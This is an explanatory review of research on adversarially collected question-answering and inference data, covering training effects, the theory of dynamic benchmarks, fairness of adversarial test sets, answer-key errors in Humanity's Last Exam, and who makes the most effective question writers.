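In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a model with slightly better scores on the task), and the third wrote questions with no model. All three worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Their instructions and base pay were nearly the same, but writers who faced a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong and could double their pay. Any systematic difference between the groups' questions must therefore come from the model and the bonus together.

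Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, of which the team used only some for training. For each passage with at least one question that had fooled BERT, they counted those questions and drew the same number for each of three datasets:

- The "fooled" set contains the questions that fooled BERT.
- The "random" set contains questions drawn at random from the five that the same group had written, whether or not they fooled BERT.
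- The standard set contains questions drawn at random from the group with no model.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions. Comparing the random set with the standard set shows what changes when people try to fool a model, and comparing the fooled set with the random set shows the effect of keeping only successful attempts. The team built three similar sets of about 14,600 questions from the ELECTRA group, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on all six sets, ten times each.

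On the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer more often when trained on the fooled set than on the standard set. The gain was 9.1 points on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, 10.2 on those that had fooled BERT and 6.3 on those that had fooled BiDAF. (These figures are from the published table; the paper's text gives 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2.) BERT benefited much less, gaining 1.9 and 0.6 points on the first two tests and losing 5 on the third.

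The team then tested the models on 12 other question-answering datasets, including biomedical research, news, trivia and school exams. BERT did worse on all 12 when trained on the fooled set than on the standard set, by more than ten points on seven of them. On SQuAD, for example, it got 42.6% of answers exactly right instead of 56.4%. RoBERTa did worse on 11. The exception was DROP, itself an adversarial dataset, where it got 34.1% right instead of 24.4%.

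Averaged over the 12 datasets, the published scores differ from those for standard questions by the following percentage points. For the last two rows, the team added each set, including the standard one, to 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled set | −9.8 | −5.9 |
| Random set | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Existing questions plus fooled set | −6.1 | −5.5 |
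| Existing questions plus random set | −1.8 | −0.7 |

The random set did much less damage than the fooled set. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than success in fooling the model, but most of the random set had fooled BERT too. The fooled set has on average 3.3 training questions per passage, out of five written, so at least about two-thirds of a random draw of the same size would have fooled BERT. Replacing at most about a third of the fooling questions with ones BERT could answer therefore removed most of the loss. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from having almost no easy questions in the training data.

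Kaushik and colleagues found that the fooled set had fewer questions of some common types. They held out 1,130 questions from each set for development. Of these, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked for them less often. Some tried tricks instead. One asked readers to find the largest number in the text and then another that was one digit less, even though the instructions ruled out questions about how the passage was written.

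The writers' wrong answers may also have caused some of the damage. If a writer highlights the wrong words and BERT finds the right ones, the software counts this as the writer's success. Keeping only the successes therefore raises the share of writers' mistakes in the data. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, so some of these mistakes must have remained.

RoBERTa did worse on 10 of the 12 datasets when trained on the existing questions plus the fooled set than when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding the standard set instead improved its results on eight. BERT, which started from much lower scores, improved on 10 of the 12 even with the fooled set.

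### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues had collected only one round of data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits of adversarial data would appear only after many rounds. To make 20 rounds feasible, they limited their natural language inference task to ten paragraphs from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday and an account of experiments on yellow fever. Workers wrote sentences that either did or did not follow from a paragraph.

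The study had three arms. In one, workers saw no model. In another, they tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model. In the third, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round on everything collected in that arm so far. Each arm produced 11,000 sentences, 550 per round. At least three other people labelled each sentence, and the team kept it only if all three agreed or if four out of five did. This left 7,684 sentences in the arm without a model, 7,102 in the one with the fixed model and 6,911 in the one with the retrained model.

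The main test was about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs. Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote them without a model and tried to make them hard and varied. After 20 rounds, the model from the retraining arm got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model got about 79% right. The model from the fixed-model arm scored between these two, and all the differences between the arms were statistically significant. People got 93.2% right.

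Standard data produced the best model in the first four rounds. It then lost its advantage because further standard examples added little, while adversarial examples continued to help. This is probably because people who write sentence after sentence about the same paragraph start to repeat themselves unless something stops them. In round 20, a worker without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", while a worker who had to fool the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts".

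Wallace and colleagues compared samples of equal size. Sentences from the retraining arm averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for standard ones, and were less similar to each other. They also contained fewer annotation artifacts. A model that saw only the sentences, without the paragraphs, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for standard data.

The team trained ALBERT, a newer model, on each set to test whether the data helped only the kind of model that had been in the loop. ALBERT scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data from the fixed-model arm and 85.8% with data from the retraining arm. The order was the same as before, but data from the retraining arm now led to only about 16% fewer errors than standard data.

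The advantage did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tried their final models on part of MultiNLI and on HANS, a test designed to catch models that predict a sentence follows from a passage because it uses the same words. On both tests, all three models scored about the same as the model they had started from.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of rounds, but their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Workers in their fixed-model arm faced one unchanging model, as Kaushik and colleagues' writers did, and their data still beat standard data, though by less than data collected with retraining.

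The amount of data does not explain the difference either, since each of Kaushik and colleagues' training sets was larger than any of Wallace and colleagues'. The sets differ more in how thoroughly they cover each passage. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 sentences per paragraph, and standard data gave better results until each paragraph had roughly 200. With only three questions per passage, many obvious questions remain unwritten, and a model can still learn a lot from them. Adversarial writing seems to become worthwhile once the obvious examples run out. This account fits both studies, but nobody has tested it by varying the number of examples per passage in question answering.

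The two studies also used different tests. Wallace and colleagues found a gain on new sentences about familiar paragraphs, but no gain on tests from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues found their losses on datasets from other sources. Neither study therefore gives much reason to expect that adversarial examples will make a model better in general, though they disagree about whether such examples make it worse.

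Mixing adversarial and ordinary data might explain that disagreement. RoBERTa had already trained on three large inference datasets before Wallace and colleagues gave it their examples, whereas Kaushik and colleagues mixed in at most 23,100 ordinary questions. But mixing offers less protection than the earlier studies suggest, because it seems to preserve performance on the dataset mixed in but not on all others. Nie and colleagues tested for harm on SNLI and MultiNLI, and Bartolo and colleagues on SQuAD, which were the same datasets they had mixed in. Kaushik and colleagues saw the same protection on held-out questions from their own existing data. RoBERTa got 41.4% of these exactly right when trained on the fooled set alone, and 72.6% with the existing questions mixed in, almost as much as with the existing questions alone. On the 12 other datasets, however, the mixture still did more than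 five points worse on average than standard data.

The proportions of the mixture may also matter. *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) reports that, for a training set of fixed size, including a moderate share of pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels improved BERT's performance significantly. These pairs are closer to Vidgen and colleagues' edited pairs than to examples that fooled a model, so the result supports mixing only indirectly.

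Nie and colleagues compared verified errors with unverified examples in training sets of the same size and found the verified errors much more valuable, especially in later rounds. But Kaushik and colleagues found that the fooled set was worse than the random set on most tests. Checking may explain the conflict, since at least two people had confirmed each of Nie and colleagues' verified errors, while most of the fooled set had gone unchecked. The choice of tests may also explain it. Nie and colleagues report that training on unverified examples from later rounds left the model at chance, which would make sense only if they were using the adversarial tests. On such tests, Kaushik and colleagues found little difference between the fooled and random sets for RoBERTa. Checking every question and then comparing successful and failed attacks as training data, on both adversarial and non-adversarial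 tests, could settle the matter.

### A theory of why more rounds may not help

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much the cycle could improve models even if everyone did their job perfectly. In their idealised version, a fixed population contains every example of interest, and developers can always train a model that errs on at most a small share ε of its training examples. After each round, annotators find all the examples in the population that the latest model gets wrong. The next model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and each set of errors found so far. All the models vote on how to classify a new example.

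Three rounds are enough for a large improvement. Suppose the original data represents the population well, so the first model errs on at most ε of the population.

1. The second model trains on a mixture that is half original data and half errors of the first model. It may get a share ε of this mixture wrong. Even if all its mistakes fall in one half, it gets at most 2ε of that half wrong. It therefore repeats at most 2ε of the first model's errors, and the two models are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the population. By the same reasoning, the second model errs on at most 2ε of the population overall.
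2. The third model's mixture has three equal parts, so it gets at most 3ε of any part wrong. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first model's errors and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second's.
3. A vote of three models fails only where at least two of them are wrong, which is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of the population.

If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of examples, about a ninth of a single model's error rate. Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers original data that differs from the population. They state only that the error is of the order of ε².

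They also prove that further rounds don't guarantee a better result. However many rounds there are, and however developers weight the data and the votes, in some cases the vote still errs on at least ε²/8 of the population. This is because later models can repeat earlier errors. By the 20th model, an equal mixture has 20 parts, each making up 5% of the training data. A model that is allowed to get 5% wrong can then fail on an entire part and repeat every error that annotators found in some earlier round.

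This is a worst-case result, and a lucky sequence of models could do better. To see what usually happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process without human writers on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In each round they gave more weight to the examples the latest model got wrong and less to those it got right. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The vote's error still levelled off above zero, and runs that began badly tended to stay bad.

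Incorrect labels make the outlook worse. Suppose 5% of the population has random labels and a model learns everything else perfectly. Its remaining errors are then all on randomly labelled examples, so annotators who collect its errors will collect only those examples. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of randomly labelled examples exceeds ε, these examples come to make up a substantial part of the training data. This strengthens the suspicion that unchecked answers damaged Kaushik and colleagues' fooled set. In Adversarial NLI, where people did check the answers, only about half of the apparent errors passed verification.

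Wallace and colleagues' 20 rounds, the longest run that Shirali and colleagues knew of, do not fit the idea that progress stops after three. Adversarial data fell behind standard data at first and overtook it only after the fourth round, and scores began to level off only near the 20th. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the experiment departed from its assumptions in several ways:

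- Real annotators do not find all of a model's errors. Wallace and colleagues' workers wrote 550 sentences a round, only some of which fooled the model, so many real rounds may be needed to do the work of one ideal round.
- The theory ignores the limits of small datasets. In the experiment, later rounds also helped simply because they added data.
- The guarantee applies to a vote of all the models, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested single models that they had trained on all the data up to a given round.
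- The theory is informative mainly when errors are already rare. With the constants above, 11ε² is smaller than ε only if ε is below about 9%. The final model in the experiment still got 15.6% of the test wrong.

Shirali and colleagues suggest that the bottlenecks seen in practice are inherent in the design, but the experiments so far offer little support for this. Kaushik and colleagues' losses appeared after a single round, before forgetting could contribute. Wallace and colleagues' models were probably too inaccurate to be near the theoretical limit. The theory is more convincing as a warning about incorrect labels and about what might happen to a system that is already very accurate.

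Shirali and colleagues also propose a more elaborate design. Developers run the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes to the starting data, and then combine the three resulting votes in a final vote. This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of annotation and, they acknowledge, would be much harder to organise.

### Current language models

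No one appears to have repeated either controlled study with a current language model, and the older results give conflicting hints about what would happen. BERT and RoBERTa learned from questions that BiDAF could not learn from, so more capable models might get more out of adversarial examples. But Wallace and colleagues' adversarial data gave the newer ALBERT a smaller advantage than it gave RoBERTa. Coverage is still a problem. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), small fixed collections of attacks cannot cover the variety of open-ended language, and models trained to resist harmful requests still fail when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

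## Whether a test built to fool a model measures progress

Examples that make poor training data might still make a good test. Nie and colleagues intended Adversarial NLI to measure progress "even for as yet undiscovered models and architectures". The objection has three premises. The examples are in the test because a particular model failed them, so the test is harder for that model and similar models than for others. The examples may not resemble what people ordinarily ask of a model. And because each round uses new examples, nobody can compare this year's scores with last year's.

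### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, make the fullest case against measuring progress with tests built to fool a model. They agree that fixed benchmarks are failing, because models match people on them and still get simple examples of the same skills wrong. But they argue that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can do well on such a test by making fewer errors than the model in the loop, or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out questions that only the new model would get wrong. A developer could deliberately make the errors differ by avoiding the texts used to pretrain the model in the loop, so that the two models share fewer weaknesses.

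An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and they share 120 of their errors. With A in the loop, the test consists of the 200 questions that A got wrong. A scores zero, and B, which answers 80 of them correctly, scores 40%. With B in the loop instead, B would score zero and A 40%. The example also includes C, a weaker model whose errors are unlike A's, and A2, a new version of A that corrects 50 of A's errors and makes no new ones.

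| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 200 that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 75% | 60% |
| A2 | 85% | 25% |

C is the worst of the four models and comes first on the adversarial test. A2 is the best and comes third.

Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, looked for this effect in real data in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Their main experiments used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from an existing dataset, rather than human writers. They ran it with each of 18 models as the adversary. They first trained the adversary on a small part of the task's training data, then used it to turn each example into a list of numbers. AFLite fits many simple classifiers to those numbers, each on a different random portion of the training data. It removes the test examples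 that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few examples qualify for removal.

The team did this for SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model that served as its own adversary never rose in the ranking, and it usually fell several places unless it was already near the bottom.

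Some of the changes in rank were probably due to chance. After filtering with strong adversaries, all the scores on SNLI and MultiNLI lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. But no model moved up when it was its own adversary, as some would have by chance alone.

There is less evidence on tests that people wrote. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa had been in the loop and scored well below chance, Phang and colleagues found that most other models scored close to chance. On the questions in *Beat the AI*, stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones. Only two of the 18 models had been in the loop for either dataset, so the team drew no firm conclusion.

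Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, measured the average probability that each model assigned to the right label. On round 2 examples that depended on numbers, BERT averaged 0.29, and the RoBERTa model later used in round 3 averaged 0.50. On similar examples from round 3, which writers had aimed at that kind of RoBERTa model, BERT averaged 0.34 and RoBERTa only 0.20. The order reversed in the same way for the other four types of reasoning they studied. BERT did no better than guessing on round 3, so its lead there comes from RoBERTa's handicap rather than any skill of its own.

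Their figures also support the claim about related models. The predictions of the two large RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3 had a correlation of 0.70, as did those of BERT and ALBERT. Several other models agreed with one another but had slightly negative correlations with the RoBERTa family. A test built to fool one RoBERTa model will therefore tend to lower the scores of the others too.

### Lost coverage and disputed labels

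Selection also removes questions that the model in the loop can already answer. If it handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose few points. Kaushik and colleagues saw early signs of this when writers who faced BERT asked fewer questions about dates. Bowman and Dahl argue that a valid benchmark should cover the full range of language used in its task, so that a clear improvement on it should also show up on any other reasonable test of that task.

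They also want benchmarks to have reliable labels, enough statistical power to detect real differences between models, and no reward for harmful social biases. Choosing examples that models fail helps most with statistical power. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to tell a model that scores 81% from one that scores 80%, but that telling 98.1% from 98% takes about a hundred times as many. The usual formula for comparing two independent percentages gives about twelve times as many. They calculate that a dataset of 500,000 examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million. A hard test can be much smaller, which is much of the appeal of adversarial data.

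Unreliable labels are a greater problem for adversarial tests than for ordinary ones, because a filter that selects a model's failures also keeps examples where the model's answer was reasonable. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. Either answer is reasonable, but the filter will keep the example if the model's answer differs from the label.

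Phang and colleagues found this pattern in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each test example. People agreed strongly on the examples that AFLite removed first. With stronger adversaries, they agreed less on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest having models predict how people's answers divide, since marking only the majority answer as correct hides the disagreement.

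Having other people check the examples seems to limit the damage. Williams and colleagues report that a linguist who reviewed all 3,200 development examples in Adversarial NLI disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels and found about 3% of the examples ambiguous. Testing people on the same questions also helps. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, people clearly outscored the models, so faulty questions cannot account for all the models' errors.

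### How Dynabench's designers replied

Kiela and colleagues accepted most of these concerns and proposed a remedy for each premise.

To avoid penalising one model, Kiela and colleagues would put several models with different designs in the loop, as they had begun to do in the fourth round of natural language inference. In the invented example, a test keeping every question that fooled either A or B has 280 questions. A and B each answer 80 of them, or 29%, so they tie as they should. But C, which was not in the loop, still has an advantage. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models, but they assume that a varied group of models comes close enough if its members are already good at the task. Phang and colleagues add that using several adversaries would not solve the problem of disputed labels, because it arose with every adversary they tried.

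The remedy for unnatural examples is to add ordinary ones, preferably from real use, so that the test covers both average and worst cases. This also restores some of the lost coverage. It works best if developers report the two scores separately. In the invented example, the score on all 1,000 questions shows that C is the weakest model, but an average of the two columns would rank it first.

For comparisons over time, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on all past rounds as well as good fixed tests, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They note that in software development it would be foolish to throw away old tests after writing new ones. Old models still have to be run on the new rounds, which they hoped to automate by having developers upload their models to Dynabench. They also point out that researchers are already used to changing tests. Machine translation contests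 use new material every year, and nobody compares a score from 2014 with one from 2016.

That last reply accepts the premise, but fixed benchmarks often don't allow such comparisons either. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks in their announcements, but 63.2% of these were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release.

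The objection is weaker against a live contest. Bowman and Dahl suggest periodic competitions in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard each is to fool. Each system then faces attacks aimed at it, so none is penalised for having been the one used to build the test. This resembles Meta AI's proposal to judge models by how often people fool them. The comparison is fair only if the writers, the passages and the number of tries are the same for every system. In Adversarial NLI, all of these changed between rounds or could have.

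### What the errors can diagnose

Even a test that ranks models badly can help developers see what a model gets wrong. Williams and colleagues had a linguistics expert tag every Adversarial NLI development example with the kinds of reasoning a person would need to label it. There were 40 tags, and the work took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 examples, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the broad categories and 75% on the finer ones.

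The tags give a more complete picture of how the attacks changed. The share of examples that depended on numbers fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 20.3% in round 3, a smaller fall than Nie and colleagues found in their sample. Over the same rounds, the share that depended on basics such as comparison, negation and idiom rose from 31.4% to 50.2%. The new sources must explain part of this shift, since numbers mattered in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples and only 3.5% of the fiction examples.

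The tags also show particular weaknesses. Over all three rounds, the RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the right label an average probability of 0.52 on examples that depended on numbers, and 0.41 on examples that depended on working out whom or what an expression referred to. A developer could use this difference, which an overall score would not show, to decide which training examples to collect next.

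Selection can also distort a diagnosis of where a model is weak. The same model averaged 0.55 on Wikipedia passages and between 0.22 and 0.26 on every other kind of text, but part of this gap comes from how the examples were collected. The other texts appeared only in round 3, where writers were trying to fool this kind of model. It is safer to compare types of example within one round, using a model that was not in the loop.

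### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released a test built in a similar way. Most of its questions require graduate-level or very specialised knowledge, and 41% are mathematical. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how the organisers built the exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed. Each question was first tested on several leading models and went forward only if they failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More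 than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine these, leaving about 6,000 candidates. From these, the organisers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 for the public exam and others for a private set.

The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) warn that a question that stumps models may be adversarial without testing advanced knowledge.

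Wrong answer keys were a bigger problem. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so nearly all of these questions would pass the filter. They would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed, or 16%, before any expert had looked at them. The experts therefore had to remove many more errors than the contributors' own error rate would suggest.

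The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam seem to have missed a good number of faulty answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's organisers then checked a health-related subset themselves and found that experts disputed 18% of the answers, or 25% counted another way.

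Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the exam, separates errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution, because a question can be sound even when its reference answer is wrong.

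Nevertheless, scores rose quickly. In the original comparison, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 25.3%. Several generations of models have followed.

The rise overstates the progress by an unknown amount. Questions entered the exam only if leading models of the time failed them, so those models were bound to score near zero. The *Nature* version calls the low scores "partially by design" and warns that small changes near zero mean little. Later models were not used to select the questions, which gives them the kind of advantage B has over A in the invented example. Their developers could also see the public questions. But neither advantage guarantees a high score, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and scored only 7.8%.

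An expert-written test like this may therefore not stay useful for long, even if its questions are very hard. Phan and colleagues presented the exam in 2025 as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version, a year later, drops that description and notes that models often go quickly from near zero to near perfect on a benchmark. Errors in the answer key shorten a test's usefulness further. If 16% of the answers in the key were wrong across the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the key.

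### Newer ways of choosing questions

Some recent tests are meant to be adversarial without depending on one model's failures. For *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in political theory wrote 2,895 questions about values in a Chinese context. Each question gives the model a role, such as doctor or diplomat, and contains a false premise or a logical trap. A model rated the drafts for relevance and ingenuity, and people reviewed them, but the selection did not depend on whether the tested models failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 87 out of 100 across the three main groups of values, and the next best of the 16 models averaged 61.

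One weakness of the scoring is that Doubao-Seed-1.6 wrote the marking criteria, graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. But it finished only fourth, and two other models that regraded a sample of the answers ranked six of the tested models in the same order as it did.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) uses a looser version of the filter. Contributors submit mathematical questions with a single answer that is practically impossible to guess, and the organisers accept a question if at most three of five models solve it. The guidelines exclude questions that models fail because they have not yet learned the source material or for trivial reasons, such as taking a variable called π for the number. Since at least two models must fail, one model's peculiar mistakes cannot get a question into the test, but questions that most of the models can answer are still eligible.

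## Whether experts, crowdworkers or machines make the better adversary

As models improve, their errors get harder to find, so it matters more who looks for them. Crowdworkers fooled the later models of Adversarial NLI less than one time in ten, and in *Beat the AI* they took longer over each valid question as the model in the loop got stronger. When Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, they predicted that linguists skilled at probing a model's limits would "become essential". They expected experts to do much better than crowdworkers at first, but they also expected the experts' success rate to fall quickly if retraining worked.

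No one appears to have tested the prediction by having experts and crowdworkers attack the same model on the same passages. The evidence comes from separate studies of each group.

### Quiz writers who see the model's evidence

In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues had already recruited another kind of expert, people who write questions for Quizbowl, an academic quiz for schools and universities. Each question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, hardest first, and players can interrupt as soon as they know it. Good writers are therefore used to making clues difficult but fair.

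As the writers typed, an interface showed them the system's five best guesses, the point where it first got the answer right, and the words that contributed most to its guess. In the paper's worked example, the answer is Brahms. The first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the music behind his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the system answers correctly almost at once. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer describes him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead, and the system guesses Chopin. The title of the piece then gives the answer away again, so the writer puts it in German.

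In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. They aimed 807 at a search-based system, which matches the words of a question against stored text, and 406 at a small neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the team read human players 60 of them and 60 ordinary championship questions. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial ones earlier. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a team of similar strength on adversarial ones.

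Skilled writers can find questions that people answer easily and machines get wrong. Every writer was skilled and had the interface, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues, which they had not realised were so common. But one writer repeatedly changed the words the interface highlighted, failed to trick the neural network and gave up.

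### Linguists in the 2022 contest

A contest in 2022 tested linguists more directly. Each team wrote 100 questions on Dynabench, each answerable with a continuous stretch of a short passage, and tried to fool the strongest available model for the task. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry, by linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. The team reported that 62% of its questions fooled the model, though the organisers had not yet checked the answers.

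The team listed features of language and kinds of reasoning that they expected to be difficult, tested them in pilot experiments and kept those that worked best. The model handled most of them well, and only a few fooled it more than half the time. One of the most useful was to ask about someone mentioned briefly in a passage mainly about another person. Questions about time also worked well, although few passages allowed them. In one passage, the Opry, a live radio show, moved to one theatre in October 1934 and to another on 13 June 1936. When asked where the show was on 13 June 1935, the model chose the second theatre, apparently because the day and month matched.

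For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions and recorded their time. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. By their own count, 45 of the questions fooled the model and were scored correctly. The model got ten more wrong, but the software gave it credit because its answers shared enough words with the team's answers. For example, the software accepted the film "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the right answer was a sequel to that film.

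Working alone, a member of this team needed about 26 minutes for each success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. The elapsed time was 23 to 26 minutes in every case, so extra people added labour without speeding up the work. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups did better, but they did not measure it. The numbers in both studies are small.

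Practice also seems to have mattered. Members of Romero Diaz and colleagues' team, when working alone, raised their success rate from zero to 61% over four sessions. Crowdworkers who write only a handful of questions don't get this chance to learn.

Both teams admitted that many of their successful questions were unusual. One question by Romero Diaz and colleagues begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They doubted that such questions would be useful in real applications and suggested that platforms should also score how natural a question is. Kovatchev and colleagues answered this kind of criticism by arguing that people can understand unexpected sentences, so a good system should too.

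The contest supports the prediction that expertise would help, but that expertise need not be in linguistics. The hate speech project on Dynabench trained its own analysts, and Humanity's Last Exam recruited specialists in the subjects it tested.

### Crowdworkers with a question generator

Crowdworkers may also do better with help from a machine. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, tested what they call generative annotation assistants, which suggest questions while a person is writing. The procedure is as follows:

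1. A worker reads a Wikipedia passage and highlights an answer. In some versions, the software suggests the answer too.
2. The worker can press a button to see a question for that answer, written by a language model fine-tuned on existing questions.
3. The worker accepts the question, edits it, rejects it or asks for another.
4. A separate question-answering model tries to answer. If it fails and the question proves valid, the worker earns a bonus.
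5. Three other workers check the question and answer.

The team compared 20 versions of the procedure and collected 2,000 checked questions with each. They varied the questions used to train the generator and the order of its suggestions. The first suggestions could be the questions the generator ranked as most likely, those the answering model did worst on, or those it was least certain about. The team then trained a new model on each set.

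The table gives results for five versions. In the assisted versions shown, the generator had learned from the adversarial questions in *Beat the AI*. The last three columns give the trained models' F1 scores. MRQA is a collection of question-answering datasets from various sources.

| How workers wrote questions | Median seconds per question | Verified model error rate | Seconds per verified error | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa | MRQA |
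|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to fool, no help | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Model to fool, no help | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Model to fool, suggested questions, hardest first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Model to fool, suggested questions and answers, likeliest first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Model to fool, suggested questions and answers, hardest first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

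With the best software help, workers fooled the model about five times as often as without it, and the time for each verified error fell from 81 minutes to 11. Workers trying to fool the model gained little speed from suggested questions alone, and became much faster only when the software also proposed answers. When there was no model to fool, suggested questions alone cut the median time from 57.2 seconds to 37.5.

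These times also allow a fairer comparison with the linguists, who faced a model from the same line of research in the 2022 contest. Counting all their sessions, Romero Diaz and colleagues spent about 40 minutes of working time on each success, half as long as unaided crowdworkers and more than three times as long as the best-assisted ones. The comparison is rough. The linguists could skip unpromising passages, and nobody had yet checked their successes, while the crowdworkers had less reason to persist because they were also paid for questions that failed. Still, it suggests that a good tool can make up for a lack of expertise, at least on this narrow task.

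The suggestions had a mixed effect on the trained models. The best version scored 6.1 points higher than unaided adversarial writing on questions that had fooled BERT, and 3.8 points higher on those that had fooled RoBERTa. But every version that combined suggestions with a model to fool did worse than unaided adversarial writing on MRQA and on questions that had fooled the weaker model BiDAF. The suggestions seem to have steered workers towards the kinds of question the generator had learned from, with some loss of breadth. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that the best version depends on which test a developer cares about.

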